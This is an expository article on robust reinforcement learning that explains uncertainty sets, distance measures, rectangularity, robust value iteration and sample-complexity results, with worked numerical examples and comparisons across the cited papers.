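# Known and unknown uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning, and what a bound alone guarantees in transfer

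## What an uncertainty set is and which parts of it can be unknown

Robust reinforcement learning trains a decision-making policy to perform acceptably even when the environment differs from the one that supplied the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns high reward in one environment, and most of its theory assumes the policy will run in that same environment. Robust methods instead consider a set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set (or "ambiguity set" in some papers), and look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across that set.

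Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, describe several sources of the mismatch in robotics. Temperature and friction drift after deployment. A model estimated from limited experience is biased. Engineers also often train in a simulator for safety and speed, and the simulator never quite matches the real robot. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, prove that if this mismatch is ignored, the best policy for the training model can do worse, in the worst case, than picking actions at random.

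### One model, then a set of models

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The value of a policy is the reward it collects on average, with rewards $t$ steps away shrunk by $\gamma^t$:

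$$V_P^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big],\qquad\text{starting from } s_0=s.$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of the ideas in this field. From a start state, the agent goes to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, and then returns to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$, and action 2 does so with probability $1-p$. An agent that always takes action 1 has value $p\,\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.8$, this is $0.8\times 4.74=3.79$, and no policy does better.

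Now suppose that nobody is sure of $p$. A robust MDP keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount, but lets the transition model be any member of an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst member, and the robust problem is to make that as high as possible:

$$V_{\mathcal U}^\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V_P^\pi(s),\qquad \max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}V_P^\pi(s).$$

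Researchers often describe the inner minimum as a choice made by an opponent called "nature". In Grand-Clément's basic formulation, nature picks one model and keeps it, but in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021), it can pick a new one at every step.

Most uncertainty sets are balls. They contain every model that lies close enough to a central one:

$$\mathcal U=\left\{P:\ D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P^{\circ}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho\ \text{ for all } s,a\right\}.$$

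The central model $P^\circ$ is the nominal model, usually the simulator or training environment. $D$ is a distance measure between two probability distributions, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest distance the set allows. Some methods use a separate radius for each state and action.

In the example, suppose the nominal $p$ is 0.8 and can be off by as much as 0.4, so that $p$ lies anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Always taking action 1 now has a robust value of only $0.4\times4.74=1.89$. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, for a value of 2.37, and no policy has a higher robust value. So the policy that is optimal for the nominal model guarantees less than random choice, which is a small example of the result of Dong and colleagues. But if $p$ really is 0.8, the robust policy gets 2.37 when it could have got 3.79. The difference of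 1.42 is its conservatism, the return it gives up in the actual environment to guard against models that do not occur. With a narrower set, where $p$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, action 1 remains optimal with a robust value of 3.32, and the robust policy gives up no return if the nominal model is right.

### Distances and shape

A radius is meaningful only when the distance it measures is specified. Three distances are common, and one pair of distributions is enough to compare them. Suppose the agent moves to the good and bad states with probabilities $p=(0.8,\,0.2)$ under the nominal model and $q=(0.6,\,0.4)$ under an alternative model.

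- Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, which equals $\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$. Here it is 0.2. It always lies between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues use the $\ell_1$ distance, the same sum without the factor of one half, so their radius $\rho$ corresponds to a total variation radius of $\rho/2$.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_i q_i\ln(q_i/p_i)$. Here it is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.8)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.2)\approx0.105$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different number, 0.092, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.
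- Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability, where moving an amount $m$ over a distance $d$ costs $m\times d$. If the good and bad states lie one metre apart, it is $0.2\times1=0.2$; if they lie five metres apart, it is 1.

The choice of measure affects which models the set can contain. KL divergence is infinite when $q$ allows an outcome to which $p$ gives probability zero, so a KL ball around a simulator, however large its radius, contains no model that allows an event the simulator rules out. A total variation ball can contain such a model. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are, but it requires a distance between states. By Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and Zou quote, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL of 0.105 thus guarantees a total variation of at most 0.23, while the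 true total variation in the example is 0.2. A bound on total variation does not, in general, give a finite bound on KL.

Some sets do without a distance. Wang and Zou mix the nominal model with an arbitrary distribution in fixed proportions, $(1-R)P^\circ+Rq$, a construction that they take from robust statistics under the name of contamination. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out the same kind of set in detail and leaves sets based on the three distances above to later work. With $R=0.2$ and the nominal 0.8, the probability of the good state ranges from 0.64 to 0.84, while the total variation ball of radius 0.2 runs from 0.6 to 1. The contamination set always lies inside the ball, so guarding against the ball is the more conservative choice. (Wang and Zou note the inclusion but draw the opposite conclusion from it, which looks like a slip.)

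A set's shape also depends on how uncertainty in one state or action relates to uncertainty in others. A set is rectangular if nature can choose the worst transitions separately for each state (s-rectangular) or for each pair of state and action (sa-rectangular). The example above was s-rectangular, because a single $p$ governed both actions in the start state. If nature can instead pick a separate $p$ for each action, it can lower action 1's chance of success to 0.4 and action 2's to zero at the same time. The coin toss is then worth only 0.95, and the robust policy changes to always taking action 1, even though the set's centre and radius are the same as before.

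Researchers assume rectangularity mainly because it lets them solve the problem with a robust version of the Bellman equation. For general sets the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for every case, and Grand-Clément shows that this holds even for finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy. The drawback of rectangular sets is that they can include unrealistic models. A floor's friction is one number that affects every state, yet a rectangular set includes models in which the floor is slippery in one state and sticky in the next. Several papers exclude some unrealistic models. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, remove models they consider implausible from existing sets, and *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires every member of the set to be a valid probability distribution,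 a condition that related work had relaxed.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule between 1939 and 1950. It selects the decision whose lowest possible payoff is highest, and it needs no probabilities for the possible states of the world. Robust optimisation later applied the rule to mathematical programming, where a solution is acceptable only if it meets the constraints for every parameter value in some set.

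Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory rests on Iyengar (2005) and on Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), who showed that dynamic programming, the standard way of solving an ordinary MDP, also works for the robust problem when the set is rectangular. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) summarizes their starting assumption, which is that the decision-maker does not know the true parameters but has a set that contains them. Much of the later literature relaxes parts of this assumption.

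### Four things a learner may or may not know

"Knowing the uncertainty set" bundles together four pieces of knowledge, and a learner can have some of them without the others.

One part that can be unknown is the centre, which is the nominal model. The learner may have this model as a table of probabilities, or it may only be able to draw samples from it. Panaganti (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assumes a simulator that returns samples on request. Wang and Zou use only a single ongoing trajectory. The learner of Dong and colleagues has to explore the nominal environment while its performance already counts.

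The modeler usually chooses the shape of the uncertainty set rather than inferring it from the environment. This means choosing a divergence, such as total variation or KL, and either s-rectangularity or sa-rectangularity. Ease of computation strongly influences these choices.

A paper can call the radius known in two different senses. For Wang and Zou, the radius $R$ is a design parameter. The user sets it higher to get a more cautious policy, and the algorithm solves the problem for that $R$. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a factual assumption, that the source environment, where training takes place, and the target environment, where the policy will run, differ by at most $\Gamma$. It also assumes that the learner knows $\Gamma$. The actual distance may be far smaller, and the learner cannot tell from source data.

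Finally, coverage is the property that the target lies inside the set. If it does, the policy's value in the target is at least its robust value, because the robust value is the minimum over the set. If it does not, the robust value need not be a lower bound on the policy's value in the target. For example, the policy has a robust value of 3.32 on the earlier narrow set, with $p$ between 0.7 and 0.9, but it earns only 1.42 if the target has $p=0.3$. A policy can still exceed its robust value in an uncovered target, as this one would at $p=0.95$, but no theorem about the set can establish whether it will.

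These distinctions give four main cases.

| Case | Centre | Shape | Radius | Is the target covered? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set known | Known exactly | Known | Known | Yes, by assumption | Iyengar; Nilim and El Ghaoui |
| Shape and radius known, centre sampled | Samples only | Known | Known, as a design parameter | Only if the user's choice of radius was large enough | Wang and Zou; Panaganti; Dong and colleagues |
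| Only an upper bound on the radius known | Source model, known or sampled | Chosen by the designer | Upper bound on the distance from source to target | Yes, if the bound is true | Zhang, Jia and colleagues |
| No explicit set | Training environment | Generated during training, or implicit | A hand-set scale, or none | Nothing ensures it | Zhang, Wang and Boedecker |

The second and third rows can lead to identical computations, since a learner with only an upper bound will usually build a ball with that bound as its radius. They differ in how success is measured. In the second row, the set is part of the problem statement, and a learner succeeds by coming close to the best possible robust value. In the third row, the goal is a high return in one particular target and the set is only a means to it, so a learner can solve the robust problem perfectly and still get much less return than is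 possible in that target.

Papers use the phrase "unknown uncertainty set" for more than one of these rows. Wang and Zou describe their set as unknown, but they fix its shape and assume $R$, so their algorithm only has to estimate the centre. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker mean something closer to the last row. Their algorithm is not given a set suited to the perturbations it will meet, so it generates one during training, making it wider for the physical parameters to which the value function is more sensitive. Even there, the nominal parameters and an overall scale $\alpha$ remain inputs, so "unknown" applies to the set's proportions more than to its location or size. A convergence proof from the second row therefore does not help someone who does not know how large the set should be.

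*Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (Sun, Qi and Shen, 2024) does not fit neatly into any of the rows. It starts from a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. The whole set is known and covered at the start, and the learner shrinks it by ruling out candidates as data arrive.

### Error in an estimate and change in the world

Sun and colleagues can shrink their set because it only expresses ignorance about a single true model. In their motivating case, a hospital planning a breast cancer screening programme has three models: one from local data, one from a national research institute and one from an international meta-analysis. Each may recommend a different screening schedule, but there is one true patient population. Sun and colleagues call protection against this kind of ignorance "endogenous" robustness, and they measure their algorithm against the best policy for the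 true model.

Data reduce this kind of uncertainty at a predictable rate. Sun and colleagues discard a candidate once its distance from the observed frequencies exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations, so four times the data halves the threshold. Grand-Clément describes the continuous version, a confidence interval around each estimated probability that narrows as the transition's starting state and action are observed more often. If such a set contains the true model with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case value over the set with probability at least 95%.

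The other reason for having a set is that the environment itself will differ after training. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) mentions models whose parameters evolve over time. Dong and colleagues imagine a company that supplies policies to clients who, for privacy, refuse to say how they deploy them, so the company sees data only from its own nominal system. Sun and colleagues call robustness to such differences "exogenous". More training data makes the estimate of the nominal model more precise but doesn't change the radius. In the three-state example, 100 trials of action 1 estimate $p=0.8$ with a standard error of 0.04, and 10,000 trials reduce the error to 0.004. If clients' values of $p$ differ from the company's by up to 0.1, that range stays the same however many trials the company runs.

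A single method may have to handle both estimation error and real variation in the world. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues adds a bonus for unfamiliar states and actions, which fades as observations accumulate, while the radius $\rho$ stays where the user set it. If the world really varies, shrinking the radius to zero as the training data grow eventually produces the fragile nominal policy. But if estimation error was the only concern, a fixed radius keeps the policy more cautious than it needs to be once there is enough data.

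Transfer from a simulator to one particular robot falls between these two cases. The target is a single fixed environment, as in the hospital's case, so in principle data could identify it. But most of the data come from the simulator, and more simulated steps can't show how far the simulator is from the robot. Only observations of the target, or outside knowledge about it, can justify a smaller radius.

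## Planning when the whole set is given

A planner that has the nominal model, the distance measure and every radius needs no data. It only has to compute a policy, and for rectangular sets this computation closely resembles the one for an ordinary MDP.

Consider a machine that its owner can run fast or carefully. Running fast earns a reward of 1 per step, but at each step the machine breaks with probability $p$, and a broken machine earns nothing from then on. The nominal value of $p$ is 0.02. Running carefully earns 0.6 per step and never breaks the machine, and the owner knows this for certain. With a discount of 0.9, careful running is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. The value $V$ of fast running satisfies $V=1+0.9(1-p)V$, so

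$$V_{\text{fast}}=\frac{1}{0.1+0.9p},$$

which is 8.47 at the nominal $p$. An owner who trusts the nominal model runs the machine fast.

### The robust Bellman equation

The equation for $V$ above is a Bellman equation. It splits the value of a state into the reward now and the discounted value of whatever state comes next. In an ordinary MDP, the value of the best policy satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

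In the robust problem nature makes a choice as well. Suppose the set is sa-rectangular, and write $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ for the distributions over next states that it allows after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The minimum can go inside like this, one step at a time, even though nature is supposed to pick a whole model. Grand-Clément justifies this by fixing the agent's policy and treating nature's problem as an MDP. The states are the same, nature's actions in a state are the distributions that the set allows there, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice in each state. Together, these choices form a complete transition model, and a rectangular set contains every such combination. The step-by-step minimum therefore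 describes a model that nature could have picked.

The same argument shows that it often makes no difference whether nature must keep one model or can choose a new one at every step. If a policy depends only on the current state, switching models does not lower its worst-case return.

The right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation turns any guess $v$ at the value function into a new guess, $Tv$. This operator $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed distribution $q$, the averages of $v$ and $w$ under $q$ also differ by at most $d$, and discounting shrinks the gap to $\gamma d$. Since this holds for every $q$ and every action, taking the minimum over $q$ and then the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap again:

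$$\max_s|Tv(s)-Tw(s)|\le\gamma\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

Exactly one function therefore satisfies $V=TV$. Grand-Clément points out that this proof does not use rectangularity. Without rectangularity the solution is still unique, but it can lie below the true robust value, because the set may not contain a single model that combines the worst cases for each state.

### Robust value iteration

To find the solution, a planner can start from any guess and apply $T$ repeatedly. After $t$ updates, the error is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error. The planner can bound the current error from the size of an update. If an update changes no state's value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the guess is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution. The policy that looks best under that guess then has a robust value within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, which is $18\varepsilon$ for a discount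 of 0.9.

Take the machine with a total variation radius of 0.10 on the outcome of fast running, so that nature can raise $p$ to 0.12. Starting from zero, the first update gives 1 for fast and 0.6 for careful. Fast stays ahead through the seventh update, because a breakdown loses little while the estimated future value of a working machine is still low. After the seventh update, that estimate is 3.87. The eighth gives $1+0.9\times0.88\times3.87=4.06$ for fast and $0.6+0.9\times3.87=4.08$ for careful, and careful stays ahead from then on. The value climbs towards 6 and comes within 0.01 of it after 58 updates, while the general bound for that accuracy is 70.

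Policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration, computes the exact worst-case value of the current policy, improves the policy, and repeats. Each round requires solving nature's whole MDP, so it takes much more computation than one update of value iteration.

### The worst case in a total variation ball

Every update contains one minimisation for each state and action. For a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, solving it takes little more than sorting the next states by value. Nature may move up to $\rho$ of probability between next states. Moving an amount $m$ from a state worth $x$ to a state worth $y$ lowers the average value by $m(x-y)$ and uses $m$ of the allowed $\rho$, whichever two states they are. So nature should take probability from the most valuable next state, then from the second most valuable if the first runs out, and move it all to the least valuable.

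For example, suppose three next states have values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The nominal average is 5. With a radius of 0.1, nature moves 0.1 of probability from the top state to the bottom one, and the average falls to 4. With a radius of 0.3, it moves all 0.2 from the top state and 0.1 from the middle one to the bottom, and the average falls to 2.4.

For the machine there are only two next states, working and broken, so nature simply raises $p$ to $0.02+\rho$.

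| Radius for fast running | Worst $p$ | Robust value of fast | Value of careful | Robust choice | Return if $p$ is really 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 8.47 | 6 | Fast | 8.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 6.13 | 6 | Fast | 8.47 |
| 0.054 | 0.074 | 6 | 6 | Tie | 8.47 or 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 4.81 | 6 | Careful | 6 |

The switch happens where $0.1+0.9p=1/6$, which gives $p=0.074$ and a radius of 0.054. The guaranteed return falls smoothly as the radius grows, until it levels off at 6. If the nominal model is right, however, the return lost to conservatism jumps from zero to 2.47 at the switching radius, so an owner who cannot tell a radius of 0.05 from one of 0.06 does not know which policy to use.

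The table also depends on giving careful running a radius of zero. If careful running had the same radius as fast running, nature could break a carefully run machine too, because a total variation ball can include events that the nominal model rules out. Careful running would then be worth $0.6/(0.1+0.9\rho)$. At a radius of 0.10 that is 3.16, below the 4.81 of fast running. The robust policy would run the machine fast at every radius, even though a uniform radius looks like the more cautious modelling choice.

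### Robustness as a penalty

As long as the most valuable next state has a nominal probability of at least $\rho$, nature takes its whole budget from there, and the minimum has a closed form:

$$\min_q\sum_{s'}q(s')v(s')=\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-\rho\,\big(\max v-\min v\big).$$

The robust update is the ordinary update in the nominal model minus a penalty of $\gamma\rho(\max v-\min v)$. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation in machine learning. For the machine at radius 0.05, the penalty on fast running is $0.9\times0.05\times6.13=0.28$ per step. The machine's robust value equals the nominal value of a machine that earns 0.72 per step instead of 1.

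Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) use a general version of this result in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Balls in other norms lead to the same kind of penalty, but with a different measure of how spread out the values are. For a Euclidean ball, the measure is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. In every case the penalty is zero if all states have the same value, because changing the transition probabilities then doesn't change the expected value.

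Kumar and colleagues find that the worst model shifts probability in one common direction throughout the environment, and that only the size of the shift varies. This lets them write the gradient of the robust return explicitly, which makes updates faster. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the computation for one gradient update grows as $S^2A$, the same as without robustness. With a general convex solver for the inner problems, it grows as $S^4A$ for sa-rectangular sets and $S^4A^3$ for s-rectangular ones. In their experiments, the updates ran about a hundred times faster than earlier robust ones.

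The penalty can make planning too cautious because it allows negative probabilities. In the example with three next states and a radius of 0.3, it gives $5-0.3\times10=2$ instead of 2.4, because it takes 0.3 of probability from a state that has only 0.2. Kumar and colleagues accept that their set may include "absurd models" and lead to needlessly conservative policies. The formula is exact for small radii, so the extra caution matters most when the radius is large or the nominal probabilities are spread thinly over many states.

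### What rectangularity costs

All of this depends on the assumption that nature can choose separately in each state. An example adapted from Grand-Clément quantifies the loss this assumption can cause. A fair coin decides which of two one-step problems the agent faces. In problem A, its best action earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise nothing. In problem B, it can take a guaranteed 0 or gamble, winning 1 with probability $p$ and losing 1 with probability $1-p$. The value of $p$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1 but is the same in both problems.

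An agent that gambles half the time in problem B is guaranteed an average of 0.25 whatever $p$ is, because a $p$ that hurts it in one problem helps it in the other. A rectangular set allows $p$ to differ between the problems. It can be 1 in problem A and 0 in problem B, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.

The example also shows why step-by-step planning fails when parameters are shared. If the agent knows it will start in problem B, it should never gamble, because nature will choose $p=0$, but if it might have started in problem A, it should gamble half the time. The right action in a state therefore depends on what could have happened elsewhere, which a Bellman equation can't take into account.

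Planning is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so the difficulty is not limited to the usual method. The proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors, starts from a classic hard problem, which is to decide whether a round trip along given one-way roads can visit each of $n$ towns exactly once. In the corresponding robust MDP, each town is a state, and the traveller earns a reward of 1 whenever they are in the home town. The traveller makes no decisions. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, with the extra condition that the probabilities on the roads into each town must sum to 1, as those on the roads out of it do.

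Nature lowers the traveller's return by delaying visits home, but the extra condition implies that the average time between visits is at most $n$ steps. Because of discounting, a visit that comes early raises the return by more than an equally late one lowers it, so any variation in the length of the trips raises the return. The lowest possible return is therefore $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and nature can reach it only if every trip takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns. Computing the worst-case return would therefore answer the original question of whether such a round trip exists. The set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone does not make the problem easy. The problem is hard because the condition on arrivals links nature's choices in different towns. Without that condition the set would be rectangular, and nature would only have to solve an ordinary MDP.

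*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only uncertainty sets that allow step-by-step planning whatever the rewards are. The best-known alternative, the factor model, builds every transition distribution by mixing a few common factors that vary independently. A Bellman equation works for factor models if rewards don't depend on the next state. But the paper also shows that, in that case, a policy's worst-case return is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains the factor model. The factor model may therefore describe the uncertainty more realistically, but it doesn't make the evaluation less conservative. For other sets, approximate methods and algorithms for special structures remain possible.

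### Sharing a budget between actions

Within these limits, a planner can still reduce conservatism by choosing an s-rectangular set over an sa-rectangular one. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that two actions lead to a state worth 10 with nominal probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, and otherwise to a state worth 0. In the sa-rectangular set, each probability can fall by up to 0.3 independently, so the worst-case probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4 and the agent can guarantee 5. In the s-rectangular set, the two reductions can total at most 0.3. An agent that always takes the better action is still guaranteed only 5, since the whole reduction can fall on that action. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin is guaranteed 6, because it takes each action only half the time, so its overall probability of reaching the valuable state falls by at most 0.15, from 0.75 to 0.6.

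So the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to be random, and the Bellman equation has to optimise over action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ instead of single actions:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal U_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal U_s$ contains the allowed combinations of distributions for all the actions in state $s$. An optimal policy can require irrational probabilities even in a small problem where every number is rational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples of this, with two states and two actions, the optimal probability of taking the first action is $\sqrt3-1$.

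Unless the set is sa-rectangular, it also has to be convex for a policy that depends only on the current state to be optimal. In the earlier three-state example, suppose $p$ is either 0 or 1. Tossing a coin at every visit to the start still guarantees 2.37. But an agent that tosses a coin once and sees which state it reaches learns $p$, and can then reach the good state every time, for a return of 4.29. If $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1, nature chooses one half, the agent learns nothing useful from what it observes, and 2.37 is again the best guarantee.

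Early methods for s-rectangular sets passed each update to a commercial optimisation solver, which limited them to small problems. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) breaks the update into much simpler pieces. Nature can hold a state's value down to some level only if its budget is large enough to bring every action down to that level. So for a given level, the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient change to the nominal distribution for each action separately, then adds up the sizes of these changes. It searches for the lowest level whose total is within the budget. In the example, bringing the two actions down to 6 requires changes of 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to exactly the budget of 0.3.

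Ho and colleagues develop versions for sets based on the 1-norm (twice the total variation distance), the 2-norm and divergences such as KL. They report that these run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDP algorithms. For these sets, computing time is no longer a strong reason to prefer the more conservative sa-rectangular form.

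### Choosing among tied policies

A robust MDP can have several optimal policies, and they can perform very differently outside the worst case. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is 0 and both actions earn nothing, so every policy is optimal, but the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$.

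Abate and colleagues therefore also require the policy to be "best-effort", meaning that no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that every s-rectangular problem has a policy that is both robust-optimal and best-effort. Their algorithm first computes the robust-optimal policies and then keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable model. If several are left, it compares how quickly their returns change as the model moves between its worst and best cases.

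Their experiments show that ordinary solvers settle such ties arbitrarily. In a grid world, the agent could make each move with either of two actions. Both had the same worst-case chance of slipping, but one might slip less often. On a grid with 900 states, the widely used tool PRISM chose the better action in 23% of states when the input listed the worse action first, and in 87% when it listed the better one first. A second pass for the most favourable model raised the share to 100%. This pass roughly doubled the running time on that grid and added about 11% on a grid with 10,000 states.

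At the machine's switching radius of 0.054, fast and careful running both guarantee 6. The rule breaks the tie by making fast running the best-effort policy, because it earns more for every smaller $p$. At a radius of 0.055, fast running guarantees 5.97 and careful running 6, so there is no tie to break. The owner then runs the machine carefully, giving up 2.47 of nominal return to gain 0.03 in the worst case. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work.

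## Learning when the size of the set is known but its centre is not

The machine's owner knew that running it fast breaks it with probability 0.02. A learner usually has only a simulator and must estimate such probabilities from what it observes. In the most studied version of robust reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the distance measure and the radius in advance, and the learner estimates the centre of the set from samples.

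### Robust empirical value iteration

Panaganti and Dileep Kalathil assume a generative model, a simulator that draws a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Their algorithm, robust empirical value iteration (REVI), has three steps.

1. Draw $N$ next states for every pair of state and action.
2. Estimate each transition probability by the share of draws that ended in that state.
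3. Put a ball of the given radius around this estimate and run robust value iteration on it.

Suppose 10,000 draws of fast running produce 230 breakdowns, so the estimated breakdown probability is 0.023. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the worst-case probability is 0.073, and the learner computes a robust value of 6.04 for fast running. The true nominal model would have given 6.13.

Sampling error does more harm here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because each update takes a minimum. An expected value computed from sampled frequencies is correct on average, but a minimum over a ball around those frequencies need not be. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and the radius is 0.1. The probability of success can then fall to 0 within the ball, so the true worst-case value is 0. The learner computes 0.2 if the sampled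 frequency is 0.12, but 0 if it is 0.08, because a probability can't be negative. The errors don't cancel, so the estimate is too high on average.

The effective horizon $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. With rewards between 0 and 1, values can be as large as $H$, so $N$ samples for each state and action leave an error of order $H/\sqrt N$ in each update. These errors accumulate over about $H$ steps to a total of order $H^2/\sqrt N$. For a total error of $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs $N$ of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

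Panaganti and Kalathil's bound has one more factor, the number of states $S$. The learner's value function depends on the same samples as its model, so those samples could be unusually misleading for that particular function. To account for this, they bound the error for all possible value functions at once, which multiplies the required number of samples by $S$. They could not tell whether this factor is unavoidable or results only from their method of proof.

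Because its constants are large, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each state and action for the machine to come within 0.5 of the best robust value with 95% probability. Yet 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the robust value of fast running to within about 0.05. Such bounds are useful for showing how the number of samples needed grows with the size of the problem, but much less useful for deciding how many to collect.

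### What a robust policy can be worth

Panaganti and Kalathil also give a formal argument for using a robust policy when the simulator is wrong. They prove that, even when the set contains only the simulator and one alternative model, the best policy for the simulator can have a worst-case return lower than the robust policy's by a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$. This shortfall is of the largest possible order, because no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards are at most 1.

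This happens in a variant of the machine that never breaks in the simulator but breaks with probability 0.12 per fast step in the alternative model. With a discount of 0.99, fast running is worth 100 in the simulator and 7.8 in the alternative, while careful running is worth 60 in both. As the discount approaches 1, the value of careful running keeps rising, but the value of fast running in the alternative never exceeds 8.3.

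This shows how much robustness can help, but an owner whose simulator is accurate loses 40 by running carefully. The theorem doesn't help the owner find out whether the simulator is accurate, and it assumes that the alternative model belongs in the set.

In one experiment, a gambler bet on coin flips until she had 100 dollars or nothing, and the algorithm trained on a coin that landed heads with probability 0.6. As the odds on the test coin got worse, the ordinary policy's success rate dropped sharply, while the optimal robust policy did consistently better.

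### How many samples robustness costs

In *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Pierre Clavier, Erwan Le Pennec and Matthieu Geist removed the extra factor of $S$. For small radii, they also removed one factor of $H$ by using the variance of the values instead of their full range. Values can't swing by the maximum amount at every step, so their total variance along a trajectory is smaller than the full range would suggest. Shi and coauthors (2023) then found the exact rate for total variation at every radius below 1.

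*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest results for KL sets. Its algorithm is essentially REVI, so the improvement comes from the analysis.

The table gives total samples for $S$ states and $A$ actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. All rows assume a generative model and a radius $\rho$ fixed by the designer. Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Chi-square distance is $\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$, which gives more weight to changes in the probabilities of rare outcomes.

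| Set | Result | Samples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | Best possible rate | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | |
| Total variation | Panaganti and Kalathil | $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | sa-rectangular |
| Chi-square | Panaganti and Kalathil | $(1+2\rho)\,S^2AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | sa-rectangular |
| KL | Panaganti and Kalathil | $e^{H}S^2AH^4/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ | sa-rectangular; constant in the exponent left out |
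| Total variation | Clavier and colleagues | $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | Any radius; sa- or s-rectangular |
| Total variation | Clavier and colleagues | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $\rho\le 1/(4(H-1))$, and $\varepsilon$ at most of order $\sqrt H$ |
| Total variation | Shi and coauthors | $SAH^2\min(H,1/\rho)/\varepsilon^2$ | sa-rectangular; matches the lower bound |
| KL, small radius | Wang and colleagues | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $\rho\le\min(1/H^2,\,p_{\min})$ |
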